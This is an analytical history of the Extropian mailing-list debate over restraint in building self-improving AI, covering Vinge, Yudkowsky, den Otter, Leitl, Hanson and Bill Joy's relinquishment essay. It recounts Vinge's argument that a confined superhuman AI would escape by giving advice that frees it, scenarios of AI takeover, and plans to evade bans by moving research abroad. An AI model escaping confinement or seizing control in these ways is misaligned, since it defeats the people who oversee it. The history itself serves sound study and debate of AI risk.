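# Should anyone build human-grade AI? The Extropian debate on restraint and what became of it

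## The Extropians and the question they argued about

The Extropians were a loose network of transhumanists, people who want to use science and technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. They formed around a magazine in the late 1980s and gathered on an email list from 1991, with California as their centre. Around 2000, some of the list's members began to argue about artificial intelligence. Several thought that a machine able to improve itself might outgrow human control and kill everyone, and they disagreed about what someone who believed this should do. Eugene Leitl, who posted from a university address in Munich, said that people who understood the danger should hold back. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American who was trying to build such a machine, answered that someone would build it anyway, so careful people should do it first.

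### A movement of optimists

The founder, Max More, was born Max O'Connor, and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that members of the group often took new names. He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then took a doctorate in philosophy in Los Angeles. In *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2000) writes that the first issue of More's magazine, *Extropy*, appeared in the late summer of 1988 in a print run of fifty copies. By 1997, when it moved to the web, it had several thousand subscribers. More and his co-editor, who went by Tom Morrow, also founded the Extropy Institute, a non-profit that ran conferences and hosted the email list, in 1990 according to *The Subculture*, a book chapter on the movement. More recalled long afterwards, in the Roots of Progress newsletter, that the founders were two graduate students with no money.

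"Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. A reporter for The Observer (1995) attended a gathering in a Los Angeles apartment and found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians who wanted to escape the limits of biology and move out to the stars. Robert Munafo adopted the group's principles in the 1990s and later kept his distance. In *Extropianism* (2025), he interprets the whole movement as a reply to the doomsayers of his youth, such as the forecasters who expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1980s. He says those forecasts failed because they left out technological progress. People who had drawn that lesson were likely to be skeptical of later predictions of catastrophe.

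More set out the shared outlook in *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. In the version he posted to the list in July 1996, More (1996) promised to keep up the pace of progress, called timidity and stagnation unworthy, and rejected coercion even for the "good of the whole". Goertzel, a critic of the movement, thought the great majority of members were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government. He may have exaggerated, but Yudkowsky's posts fit his description. In 1999 Yudkowsky's signature line, for instance in *Re: Neurons vs. Transistors*, included the words "Voting for Libertarians". When Leitl wrote in September 2000 that he would destroy a dangerous AI laboratory by force, Yudkowsky (2000) appealed to common ground in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*: "We are all free-enterprisers here, I hope".

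A proposal to hold back research was awkward on this list because it sounded like the pessimism that members had joined to escape, and because enforcing it would require an authority of the kind they distrusted. By then the idea had a famous champion outside the list, Bill Joy, the computer scientist who in 2000 called on researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. Leitl was harder to dismiss than Joy because he was a member and shared the group's hopes for technology.

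### The debaters

Yudkowsky, who turned twenty-one in September 2000, was a research fellow of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which he and others had set up that July. Brian Atkins, who helped found and finance the institute, backed him on the list. Leitl was their most persistent opponent. Samantha Atkins, another regular, took the danger seriously but also opposed Leitl. In *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, a reply to him that October, she objected that his attitude rested on fear and said the sensible course was to guide something that would develop anyway (Atkins, 2000).

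Hal Finney was a programmer who, according to CryptoCoinsNews, worked on the early development of PGP, an email encryption program. In these arguments he tended to list the assumptions that a frightening conclusion depended on. Anders Sandberg, a Swede who was then training as a computational neuroscientist, later worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2023 he explained the mailing list's ideas on Tech Tonic, a Financial Times podcast. Dan Fabulich, who posted from a Yale address, was hard to place on either side. In *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, Fabulich (1999) doubted that coding a transhuman AI was the right course, and a year later he doubted just as firmly that anyone could talk Yudkowsky out of it.

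### The terms

Human-grade AI is a machine with roughly the general ability of a human. Most people now call it AGI, for artificial general intelligence. None of the debaters is known to have coined the phrase "human-grade AI". Atkins (2000) wrote "human-level AI" in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?* when discussing how soon such machines might come.

People on the list worried less about a machine that matched humans than about what it might do next. It might improve its own design and so become better at improving it further, a process called recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the classic argument for this in 1965. He asked readers to imagine a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine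 could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the core of the idea to a paper Good wrote in 1959, and finds that in 1951 Turing already expected machines to take control. The English writer Samuel Butler made what is probably the earliest call to give up machines in 1863, when he urged readers of a New Zealand newspaper to destroy them all before they became humanity's masters.

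Good's loop starts with a machine that already beats everyone at everything. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" only has to be good enough at reprogramming itself to get started; Goertzel describes it as a fairly simple program of moderate intelligence that can modify its own code. If such a program is possible, the dangerous step comes before any machine is as able as a human. Leitl accepted the danger but not the method. In *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, posted on 26 September 2000, Leitl (2000) argued that a mind is mostly an enormous pile of structured data, with only a few per cent of program code to process it. No team of programmers could type in that much data, so they would have to grow it by simulated evolution or copy it from a scanned brain.

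Good's argument implies that machines would become more intelligent but not how quickly, and much of the list's disagreement was about speed. A hard takeoff is a jump from roughly human to far superhuman ability, too fast for people to respond to. A soft takeoff is slow enough for people to notice trouble and correct it. Anyone who expects a soft takeoff can reasonably build first and adjust later, but if the takeoff is hard, any restraint has to come before the machine exists.

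The list discussed this for two weeks in September 1998. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay had popularized the word "Singularity", took part. In the surviving selection of posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge ranks the outcomes as he would bet on them, though he says betting would be foolish. He puts a very hard takeoff first, starting in networks of many small processors. Second is no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Gentler routes, such as enhanced human minds, come after that.

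Robin Hanson, an economist, was not persuaded. Finney had suggested that once computers could solve problems as people do, and their total power had grown to thousands and then millions of times that of humanity, problem-solving might grow in proportion. Hanson agreed that total computing power was the right measure and that it would keep growing at its usual rate. That gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, which would be astonishing for a world economy that takes about twenty years to double, but slow enough for people to see coming. He also pointed out that progress had sped up enormously over the past hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain. His reply is weak where it assumes that computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, because Good's loop is a reason to think the rate would rise, though neither side had evidence on that in 1998.

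"Singularity" had several meanings. More used it in 1996 for a time when change is so fast and radical that nobody can foresee life beyond it. Munafo connects it with a population curve that, projected forward, reaches infinity around 2027. Hanson tried to work out what Vinge meant by it and concluded with some irritation that he meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans". The dispute over restraint uses a narrower sense, the point at which smarter-than-human minds take over the pace and direction of change.

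Uploading means running a particular person's mind on a computer by copying the structure of their brain. In 1996 More listed it among the possible ways to conquer death. Vinge said that it avoids most arguments that superhuman machines are impossible, although in its most conservative form it would only produce a human mind running faster. It matters to the debate on restraint because it offers a route past human limits that starts from a human being. Leitl (2001), in *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, worried that AI would be easier to achieve than an upload.

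### Three ways of holding back

People who said nobody should build a seed AI could mean at least three things. Abstention means one researcher or group declines to build one, whatever others do. Coordinated delay means many groups agree to wait until some condition is met. Enforced prohibition means an authority stops others from building one, by law or by force.

Suppose that five groups could each build a seed AI, and one of them decides that it is too dangerous. The inevitability argument, "somebody will build it anyway," is a serious objection to that group abstaining alone, since the other four remain and its refusal changes only who builds the AI. It is a much weaker objection to an agreement among all five, because if the agreement holds, nobody builds it. Someone convinced that the other four will press on may well take that as a reason to ask for a law. Someone who thinks it wrong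 to coerce researchers has an objection to the law but not to the one group's refusal.

The posts constantly mix up whether someone should abstain from building AI and whether the law should prohibit it. In March 2000 a subscriber called den Otter wanted AI outlawed. Fabulich had already said that hoping Yudkowsky would not build the seed was "totally unrealistic", which is an argument about abstention. Fabulich (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, then added an argument about prohibition. Yudkowsky's plan began with a better programming language and a really good debugger, a tool for finding faults in programs, so Fabulich asked whether the law would ban debuggers. The difficulty of drafting such a ban does not show that Yudkowsky himself should go ahead.

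Leitl held versions of all three positions. In September 2000 he was ready to have dangerous facilities bombed, and Yudkowsky (2000), in *Eugene's nuclear threat*, noted in passing that Leitl would not have written the code himself. Eighteen months later Leitl (2002), in *Re: Revolting AI*, said that he had nothing against AI as such and thought it inevitable in the long run, but objected to building a seed while most people were still slow biological creatures tied to one planet. These views are compatible. Someone could refuse to build AI, ask others to wait until humanity is less exposed, and use force on anyone who will not wait, though each step needs a separate defence.

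More's principles apply differently to enforced prohibition, voluntary delay and abstention. He opposed enforced prohibition, though a little less flatly by 1998, when he endorsed the rule of law and called himself sceptical of coercive political solutions in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998). A voluntary delay fits his preference for "bargaining over battling". Abstention breaks no rule, and he favoured careful and cautious development of powerful technologies, but he immediately followed that with a call to surge ahead. His doctrine also has a gap, because his defence of taking risks is mainly a defence of people who experiment on themselves and accept the consequences. A self-improving AI would put everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to the experiment, and a libertarian can object to that without giving up any principle.

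### The surviving record

The posts are public, so anyone can check a quotation against them. When More posted his principles in July 1996, he mentioned that the list had just moved to a new server and that its messages were now being archived, so the first five years of discussion are much harder to recover. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a web tool for browsing the old posts, opened with about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. Its maker then added the archive of the successor list, which starts after a gap of about a year and a half, bringing the total to 256,000 messages over 20 years. The successor list was still running in April 2026, when Clark (2026) sent it *Human extinction outlook*, a post about AI forecasts.

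The copies have faults that matter for attribution. *Extropians By Subject*, the index for August 2000, lists 1,633 messages dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong. Other messages have lost their sender lines. A post of 2 October 2000, *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, which lists what must be true before a self-improving AI kills everyone, carries no name in one archive. We know Finney wrote it because Atkins (2000) quotes the text under Finney's email address in a reply sent the same day, also titled *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*. Quotations can also be misattributed. That night a different Atkins, Brian (2000), protested in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat* that another subscriber had put his name on words he had not written.

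The writers were also a small, self-selected group. *The Subculture* reports that the community grew from a few dozen people to a couple of hundred around 1990. The list later grew well beyond that, but AI was only one of its subjects. The August 2000 index is full of posts about life-extension pills, genetically modified rice, gun laws, copyright and newly discovered planets. Nobody polled the subscribers on whether to build AI, so the number who silently agreed with Leitl is unknown. People also wrote quickly. On 29 September 2000 Yudkowsky told Leitl that he was willing to "trust to good intentions" in AI programmers. Less than an hour later he posted a correction, saying he had meant that he trusted *their* good intentions and that competence was needed as well.

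## 1993 to March 2000: the case for building AI first

"Someone will build it anyway" was an old claim by the time Yudkowsky used it against Leitl. Vinge had argued for it in a March 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, and by early 2000 Yudkowsky had a plan of action that depended on it. Two beliefs he had added himself supported his case more than Vinge's claim did. The first was that some other technology would soon destroy humanity. The second, which he held most firmly at the start, was that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be moral.

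### Vinge on why nobody could stop it

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He allowed that it might never happen. At a 1992 workshop on thinking machines, most participants had put hardware parity with the human brain ten to forty years away, and a minority had thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people assume. If so, the gap might be a factor of ten billion, and hardware might stop improving long before anyone closed it.

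But Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, it was certain. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an advantage in business, war and even art, so he argued that a law against the work would just pass it to someone who ignored the law. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was in deadly fear of it.

Vinge also did not think the builders could make the result safe. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their output. Vinge argued that confinement would fail, comparing the machine to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that also let them escape. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would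 make a machine less able than one without them, and competition would favour the dangerous one.

These two parts of the paper are hard to reconcile. Vinge has good grounds for thinking that a ban is hard to keep, since each party gains by breaking it. But he assumes that the gain goes to whoever builds the machine, and he also says that a superhuman machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. A government that builds one first may therefore gain nothing from it.

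Suppose, using made-up numbers, that two governments could each build a superhuman machine. If it obeys, its builder gains 10, and if it does not, everyone loses 100. If one government holds back, the other can expect to gain by building only if the chance of disobedience is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. In that case each government will cheat on a ban, as Vinge predicts. If the chance is higher, neither has a reason to cheat as long as it trusts the other. A government that expects its rival to build may still decide to join in, since it will face the danger either way. Governments that were terrified of the machine would therefore need to trust each other to keep a ban, which is difficult but easier than keeping one when each expects to gain by cheating.

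Vinge's partial answer is that automation improves in small steps, each of which is profitable and doesn't look like the fatal one. He imagined that even the researchers would be surprised and would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. A ban would therefore have to stop profitable work well before it became dangerous. I think this is the best reading of his argument, but it shows only that a ban would be difficult. He wrote that progress would continue under a ban but did not say how fast, and even an imperfectly enforced ban might delay human-grade AI by years.

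Vinge's own conclusion was less fatalistic than the argument. He wrote that because people would start the Singularity, they had some freedom to choose how it began. He hoped that amplifying human intelligence, for instance by linking people more closely with computers, might be a safer beginning than AI. In *Technological Singularity*, a version for the magazine Whole Earth Review, Vinge (1993) admitted that he was not sure. Amplified individuals would be "a rather sinister elite", shaped by millions of years of evolved competitiveness, and a mind built from scratch might be much more benign. Yudkowsky would later argue with den Otter over this choice.

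### Why Yudkowsky wanted it soon

Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from Vinge. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post of September 1998, he recalled taking Vinge's book "True Names" out of the library and finding a sentence about a point past which the world would be beyond human understanding. He thought that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published a web essay, "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, a post of November 1996, when he was seventeen, he announced the essay to the list and gave a provisional meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

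When another subscriber asked how he could be so sure of himself, Yudkowsky replied on 3 December with an argument about goals. Most goals, he argued, serve other goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. It is useful to be able to question such goals, because the walk is pointless if there is a tissue within reach. But anyone who follows the chain to its end finds only goals that evolution or upbringing put there, and nothing justifies those. A much more intelligent mind would question them automatically and look for a goal that justifies itself. If such a goal exists, Yudkowsky reasoned, it holds for every mind, much as a first cause would not depend on anything else. A mind that found it, and let it override the goals its designers gave it, would be ethical. He concluded that the Powers, his word for superhuman minds, "will be ethical and they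 won't knock us off".

If this is right, there is hardly any reason for restraint. A machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to know that it shouldn't, so there would be nothing to gain by waiting. Safeguards would be a hazard, and Yudkowsky warned that built-in laws of robotics could backfire badly. He wrote that if there was no objective meaning to find, he did not care, ethically speaking, if the Powers ground people up for spare atoms.

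The argument has several gaps. Yudkowsky did not show that a self-justifying goal exists, and he conceded that the conclusion depended on whether such a goal could override the built-in ones. Even a mind that found and obeyed such a goal might not conclude that humans should go on living. He believed that it would, but said that part of his reasoning was unpublished. He also claimed to know a great deal about superhuman minds, though his essay's point was their "utter incomprehensibility". In 1998 Finney suggested a way to ease that tension, noting that butterflies do not understand people but know enough to keep away from them. People might similarly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds, but whether those minds would be kind does not seem simple to predict. Yudkowsky gave up the belief some years later, and Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes him as a former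 AI evangelist who changed his mind "very radically".

### Hanson's doubts about sudden growth

Being first matters much more if the takeoff is hard, since a slow one would give rivals time to catch up. Finney and colleagues spent much of the September 1998 discussion on whether the takeoff would be hard. Hanson questioned Vinge and also criticized a passage in "Staring into the Singularity" that he called the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth.

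The passage starts from the fact that computing power doubles about every two years. If computers as capable as humans take over the research, they need two years to double their own speed. Running twice as fast, they then need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to four years, at which point computing power is infinite.

Hanson understood this to mean that hardware improves in proportion to the thinking that goes into it, and he checked that against history. If all human thinking counts, hardware should have improved as the population grew, but for most of history it did not improve at all, and the doublings had not sped up to match the tripling of the population since 1930. If only hardware researchers' thinking counts, the doublings should have sped up as the profession grew. He saw no sign of that either, though he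 asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

Hanson's evidence is about the number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's passage is about their speed. Ten people working side by side duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results, so they may accomplish much less than one person who thinks ten times faster. But Hanson could have answered that factories and experiments do not speed up just because the engineers think faster.

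Yudkowsky mostly did not defend the passage. He said he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, and that an endless run of doublings was not a plausible scenario. His real reasons for expecting a jump were nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, which the passage left out. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, replied to the original passage that the feedback loop already existed, because engineers used each generation of chips to design the next. He said this had produced steady exponential growth, and he did not see why the next step would be explosive.

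Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that, with as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. He believed it would happen "Because I, personally, think I can do it", though he added that he might not be the only one. Vinge's claim that someone would build it was a prediction about other people, but Yudkowsky's was partly a statement of what he intended to do, and he could hardly offer his own plans as a reason why declining would be useless.

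### March 1999: whom to trust

By the following spring, Yudkowsky's main reason for haste was fear of nanotechnology, the hoped-for ability to build machines out of individual molecules. People on the list expected it to produce terrible weapons and perhaps "grey goo", devices that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. In a message that den Otter quoted on 25 March 1999, Yudkowsky gave humanity no more than a 30 per cent chance of surviving. He thought the most realistic date for a seed AI to go beyond human level was 2020, and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. His most optimistic date for his own design was 2006, but he thought the war could come as early as 2003. On his own figures, the war would probably come first unless somebody sped up work on AI, so he felt he couldn't be picky about what kind of Singularity he would accept.

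Den Otter argued for restraint on entirely selfish grounds. The only Singularity he wanted was one in which he became a Power himself, because any other Power would have him completely at its mercy. He thought Yudkowsky had the dangers the wrong way round, since weapons were fairly dumb tools in the hands of fairly dumb people, while a Power would be like a god. He proposed escaping to Mars, working on uploading there, and accepting almost any sacrifice to delay the Singularity until he could upgrade himself.

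Yudkowsky replied within hours. He argued that if AI Powers were hostile, human ones almost certainly would be too, so only the first person to upgrade would survive. Everyone would then have a reason to sabotage everyone else, and den Otter's own chance of being first could not exceed one in a hundred. Uploading would also come much later than AI. Yudkowsky put the earliest date for a human Power at 2025 and the realistic one at 2040. The technology it required was far more advanced than what one person would need to destroy the world. He concluded that, at almost any odds of a hostile AI, den Otter would do best by helping to create an AI Power as fast as possible.

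Other subscribers debated who should upload first. Michael Lorrey wanted to screen the first candidates with lie detectors and voice-stress analysis, and have them swear something like an oath of office. Den Otter expected this to stop only the bad liars. He thought that dangerous candidates would bribe the investigators, that the rich would refuse the tests, and that uploading might change even a kind person's ethics beyond recognition. He proposed that a small group pool its money and upload at the same moment. Yudkowsky had named Lee Daniel Crocker as the sort of altruist that any organization would choose, but Crocker wrote, in a message that Lorrey quoted, "I wouldn't trust me if I were them".

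Yudkowsky did not trust any human with the job, including himself. He would trust a mind only if he could read its source code, and said he would trust Elisson, the seed AI he was designing, over himself. That is reasonable for the AI as first built, but a seed AI rewrites its own code, so someone who had inspected the original would know little about the version that ended up with the power. In the same post he said that if den Otter ever became rich enough to go it alone, someone would get scared and "nuke his laboratories". Eighteen months later he was appalled when Leitl proposed doing much the same to AI laboratories.

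All of them assumed that the first upgraded mind would take everything. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, an article for More's magazine *Extropy*, had instead expected uploads to copy themselves quickly and cheaply until they dominated the world. Wages would fall, total wealth would rise, and natural selection would again shape human values. Nobody would win a race outright in such a crowded world, so den Otter's reasons for sabotage would be much weaker. Leitl's own case for uploading before AI, made in 2001 and 2002, rested on the safety of humanity in general.

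### The Plan to Singularity

Later in 1999, *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for a seed AI, with 2005 preferable. Yudkowsky stressed that these dates were deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not predictions. In his view, winning required creating an AI, and it had to be created before nanotechnology arrived to avoid losing. He counted anything that wiped out intelligent life in the solar system as failure, and thought a war with billions of deaths would be at least a partial failure.

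He doubted that one private team could work fast enough, so he wanted to start an industry. Volunteers would develop an open-source AI architecture, businesses would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug, and competition would then improve it. Each product would also be a step towards a program that could rewrite itself.

A short part of the plan dealt with opposition. Yudkowsky thought a complete and enforceable ban on AI research was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. In case one came, he recommended keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If that failed, volunteers could contribute encrypted code anonymously. He saw a slight chance that legislators would drop a ban once they understood that the project would leave the country. Vinge had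 predicted that a ban would pass the work to someone who ignored it, as Yudkowsky planned to do.

He used "But someone will" as a rule about publicity. If his side did not spread the idea of the Singularity, he argued, others would, so there was little point in toning it down for fear of alarming people. This is the same reasoning as in the argument for building AI, and both leave out how much sooner something happens if you do it yourself.

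### March 2000: thirty per cent against a tenth of one per cent

In March 2000 Yudkowsky asked den Otter to reopen the argument. He now had a concrete proposal (Yudkowsky 2000, *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*), a "Sysop Mind", presumably named after the system operator who runs a computer network. This would be an AI instructed to let every human upload and upgrade, and to stop any of them from harming the others. To do this it would have to stay more intelligent than everyone it governed, and it would probably control their access to the physical world. He thought a seed AI with such instructions was a realistic possibility before 2015, but that uploading a thousand people at once by then was not.

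Den Otter objected that nobody would be monitoring the Sysop. He asked how members of the list would react if a government proposed to give everyone an implant that corrected harmful behaviour, and guessed they would be furious. He proposed testing uploading on rodents, dogs and monkeys, and then having an ordinary, unintelligent computer upload the whole group. He considered building a superhuman AI Russian roulette, worth trying only when all was otherwise lost, for instance if grey goo was already eating the planet. He thought Yudkowsky should continue his research but hold off on the final steps until uploading and escape into space had clearly failed. In that case den Otter would support a temporary Sysop.

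That is a serious proposal for conditional delay, and it is more careful than anything else in the exchange. Yudkowsky replied on 13 March that a group that waits may end up switching on untested software with missiles already on the way, or may find that bans on self-improving programs have stopped the work. He also mentioned the 150,000 people who die every day. Another subscriber, writing as Technotranscendence, had made a similar point that morning, arguing that dying before the technology arrives is also a catastrophe for each individual.

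The objection about untested software also applies to Yudkowsky's own plan. He decided against giving the programmers an override because the anxiety it would cause seemed worse than the danger of not having one. "We'll just have to get it right the first time", he wrote, meaning that the design should tolerate flaws. He also considered having the AI pause partway, upload humanity and give people a couple of thousand subjective millennia before continuing. He rejected this because the AI would reason that it should improve itself a little further to make sure pausing was right. Den Otter asked how anyone could be confident about a system that changes so fast. Yudkowsky answered that if it did not turn against people within the first few hours, they were safe forever.

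By this time his views had moved a long way from those he held in 1996. He listed "AI motivations are a coinflip" among the points he and den Otter agreed on, along with the claim that nobody can coerce a sufficiently advanced mind, even by writing its source code. He still believed that above some level of intelligence a mind could see which moral decisions were objectively correct, but his case for building AI no longer depended on that, because he thought the risk was unavoidable. Den Otter quoted him later that week as saying that AI might well wipe everyone out, but that "the sooner we confront it the less chance we have" of something else doing so first.

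The next day Yudkowsky tried to get all the major Extropians to agree by comparing probabilities. He gave a Sysop at least a 30 per cent chance of working, and put any given person's chance of surviving through uploading without one at no more than 0.1 per cent. He told his readers that all that mattered was which number was larger, so they should forget their instincts and "Think like an AI".

Den Otter asked where the numbers came from. In a reply that den Otter quoted on 18 March, Yudkowsky admitted pulling the 30 per cent "out of thin air". The 0.1 per cent came from symmetry, because if a thousand people upload and only one can survive, each has one chance in a thousand. Den Otter replied that the 30 per cent could then be anything, including something below 0.1 per cent. The 0.1 per cent is no firmer, since it depends on there being a single survivor. If a hundred of the thousand uploads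 could live together, each person's chance would be 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky answered that uploads who wanted to live together would need someone to enforce the peace, and since none of them could trust a human with the job, they would end up building a Sysop themselves. Den Otter partly agreed, but suggested deterrence, or several Sysops that would outvote a faulty one, as the computers on the Space Shuttle did. I doubt anyone could have settled the matter in 2000. But the exchange shows that Yudkowsky's confidence in hurrying rested on comparing two figures, one a guess and the other derived from an assumption that den Otter had no need to accept.

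### Whether anyone wanted AI outlawed

During the same week Yudkowsky told Fabulich that he was worried because den Otter wanted to outlaw AI. He wrote that the creation of AI was inevitable as long as humanity survived, but that people could still delay it until nanotechnology had killed most of them. He thus conceded that restraint might work for a while, but he believed the delay would be deadly. His case against restraint therefore depended on whether nanotechnology was about to arrive, and he had told Hanson in 1998 that he had only a good amateur's grasp of that subject.

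In the reply that asked whether the law would ban debuggers, Fabulich also argued that once computers are big enough, someone could find an AI by brute-force search, without much insight into how minds work. If so, banning particular kinds of programming would not be enough, and governments would have to control the computers as well. He granted that den Otter might manage to upload first by setting up enough roadblocks.

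However, den Otter denied wanting a ban. Outlawing "never stopped anything", he replied that afternoon. He thought he had used the word "curbed", and he had not written that the state should do the curbing. Fabulich asked what he did mean, and den Otter replied two days later that concerned individuals would contact the scientists most likely to succeed, and their funders, and warn them that the research might wipe out humanity. He thought most of them were naive rather than evil and would probably listen to rational arguments. Everyone might then agree on a compromise, such as mass uploading with the help of some weak form of AI. If persuasion failed, he would turn to "coercive" means, which he left to the reader's imagination.

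Like Leitl that autumn, den Otter went almost directly from asking researchers to abstain to threatening them. A treaty or a public authority was the obvious middle course, but neither man thought governments could do the job. Den Otter wrote that bans would be no problem for a dedicated group like his own, and Yudkowsky similarly expected to move abroad to avoid one. Their contempt for bans is some evidence for Vinge's view that people get around prohibitions, though it comes from two people who intended to do so.

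### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky planned for a non-profit, the Singularity Institute, to pay for all this. He expected it to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people once it had a major sponsor. He hoped to find large donors among Silicon Valley millionaires and was not counting on small donations, because even charities that ask for them typically get 80 per cent of their money from a few large donors. The institute would eventually rent supercomputers to run what he called the Last Program.

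When the institute was founded in July 2000, he added a note that much of the plan was now obsolete. The institute did not intend to work in the open, and an AI industry might be unnecessary. He now thought that the seed AI might take fewer resources than he had expected, so a private research team would design it in three stages. This made his case for going first look stronger, since other small teams could also attempt such a project, and any government would find it much harder to detect. But it also meant that far fewer people would see the work or be able to object to it, and that one small group's decision to stop would have counted for more.

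## 2000: Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research

In March 2000, while Yudkowsky and den Otter were arguing about the Sysop, the April issue of Wired reached the shops with a long essay on the same fears. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000) asked people to stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge because they were too dangerous. He called this relinquishment. Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker. He had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped design several microprocessors. On 12 March, in *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction*, Garreau (2000) explained to Washington Post readers that the essay was news because it predicted "something like extinction" within two generations and came from a man who had invented much of the technology in question.

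### Why Joy was afraid

Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him predict that people would become robots or fuse with them. Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, which included a passage about people who let machines make more and more of their decisions, until turning the machines off would amount to suicide. On the next page Joy learned that the passage's author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in his reasoning.

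He then described how genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differed from the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century. The new technologies could produce things that copied themselves, so a single robot or engineered germ could become many, whereas a bomb goes off only once. A nuclear bomb required rare materials and closely guarded information, and the other old weapons tended to need large programmes, but Joy thought that knowledge alone would let a small group or even one person misuse the new technologies. Governments had developed the old weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new technologies for profit, in small steps that each looked sensible. Vinge had made much the same point about small steps in 1993.

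Much of the essay is about AI, but the argument about copying fits genetic engineering and nanotechnology better. Joy feared that genetic engineering could lead to a plague, released by accident, by an army or by a terrorist. He had stopped worrying about nanotechnology for a decade because physicists persuaded him that it might not work. In the summer of 1999 a colleague told him that electronic circuits built from single molecules were now practical, and he came to expect that a breakthrough within twenty years would make self-copying nanomachines possible. He thought a laboratory accident could then be enough to destroy the biosphere.

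On AI, Joy relied mostly on other people's arguments. Hans Moravec, a leading roboticist, had argued that in a completely free market robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could not afford to live. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would make an intelligent robot possible. From there he saw "only a small step to a robot species" that could make evolved copies of itself. He came no closer than this to Good's intelligence explosion, and he did not ask how fast the process would go, a question the Extropians had debated in 1998. A single seed AI that kept improving would be dangerous even if it never copied itself.

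Joy's most useful point about AI was his suspicion that people overestimate their ability to design things. He had spent twenty years trying to make computers as reliable as he wanted and had not succeeded. This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's plan to get AI right on the first try.

### What relinquishment would require

Joy rejected two alternatives before he proposed relinquishment. The first was to settle space quickly, as den Otter hoped to do. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, most of humanity, and suspected that the danger would follow the settlers. The second was to build defences. Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of protective nanomachines to work like an immune system for the biosphere, and Joy objected that it might attack the biosphere itself.

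Joy saw a hopeful precedent in biological weapons. The United States had given up developing them without waiting for other countries, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 followed. By Joy's account, the Americans realized that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily, so the country was safer without them. The nuclear precedent was less encouraging. In 1946 Robert Oppenheimer and others suggested handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States proposed a version of this, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, which never adopted it. The Soviet Union would almost certainly have refused it anyway.

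The history of biological weapons is also less encouraging than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged twenty years later. In July 2000 Glenn Reynolds, a law professor, published an attack on relinquishment prompted by a book on biological warfare. Brian Atkins (2000) forwarded it to the list in *Dangers of Bill Joy's nanotech-thinking, from National Review*. Still, the Soviet cheating does not undermine the reason Joy gave for the American decision to give up biological weapons. If developing them mostly gave dangerous people something to copy, the United States was safer without them whatever the Soviet Union did. The same reasoning would apply to a superhuman machine that nobody could control, but not to one that made its owner rich and safe, and Joy admitted that the new technologies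 had enormous commercial promise.

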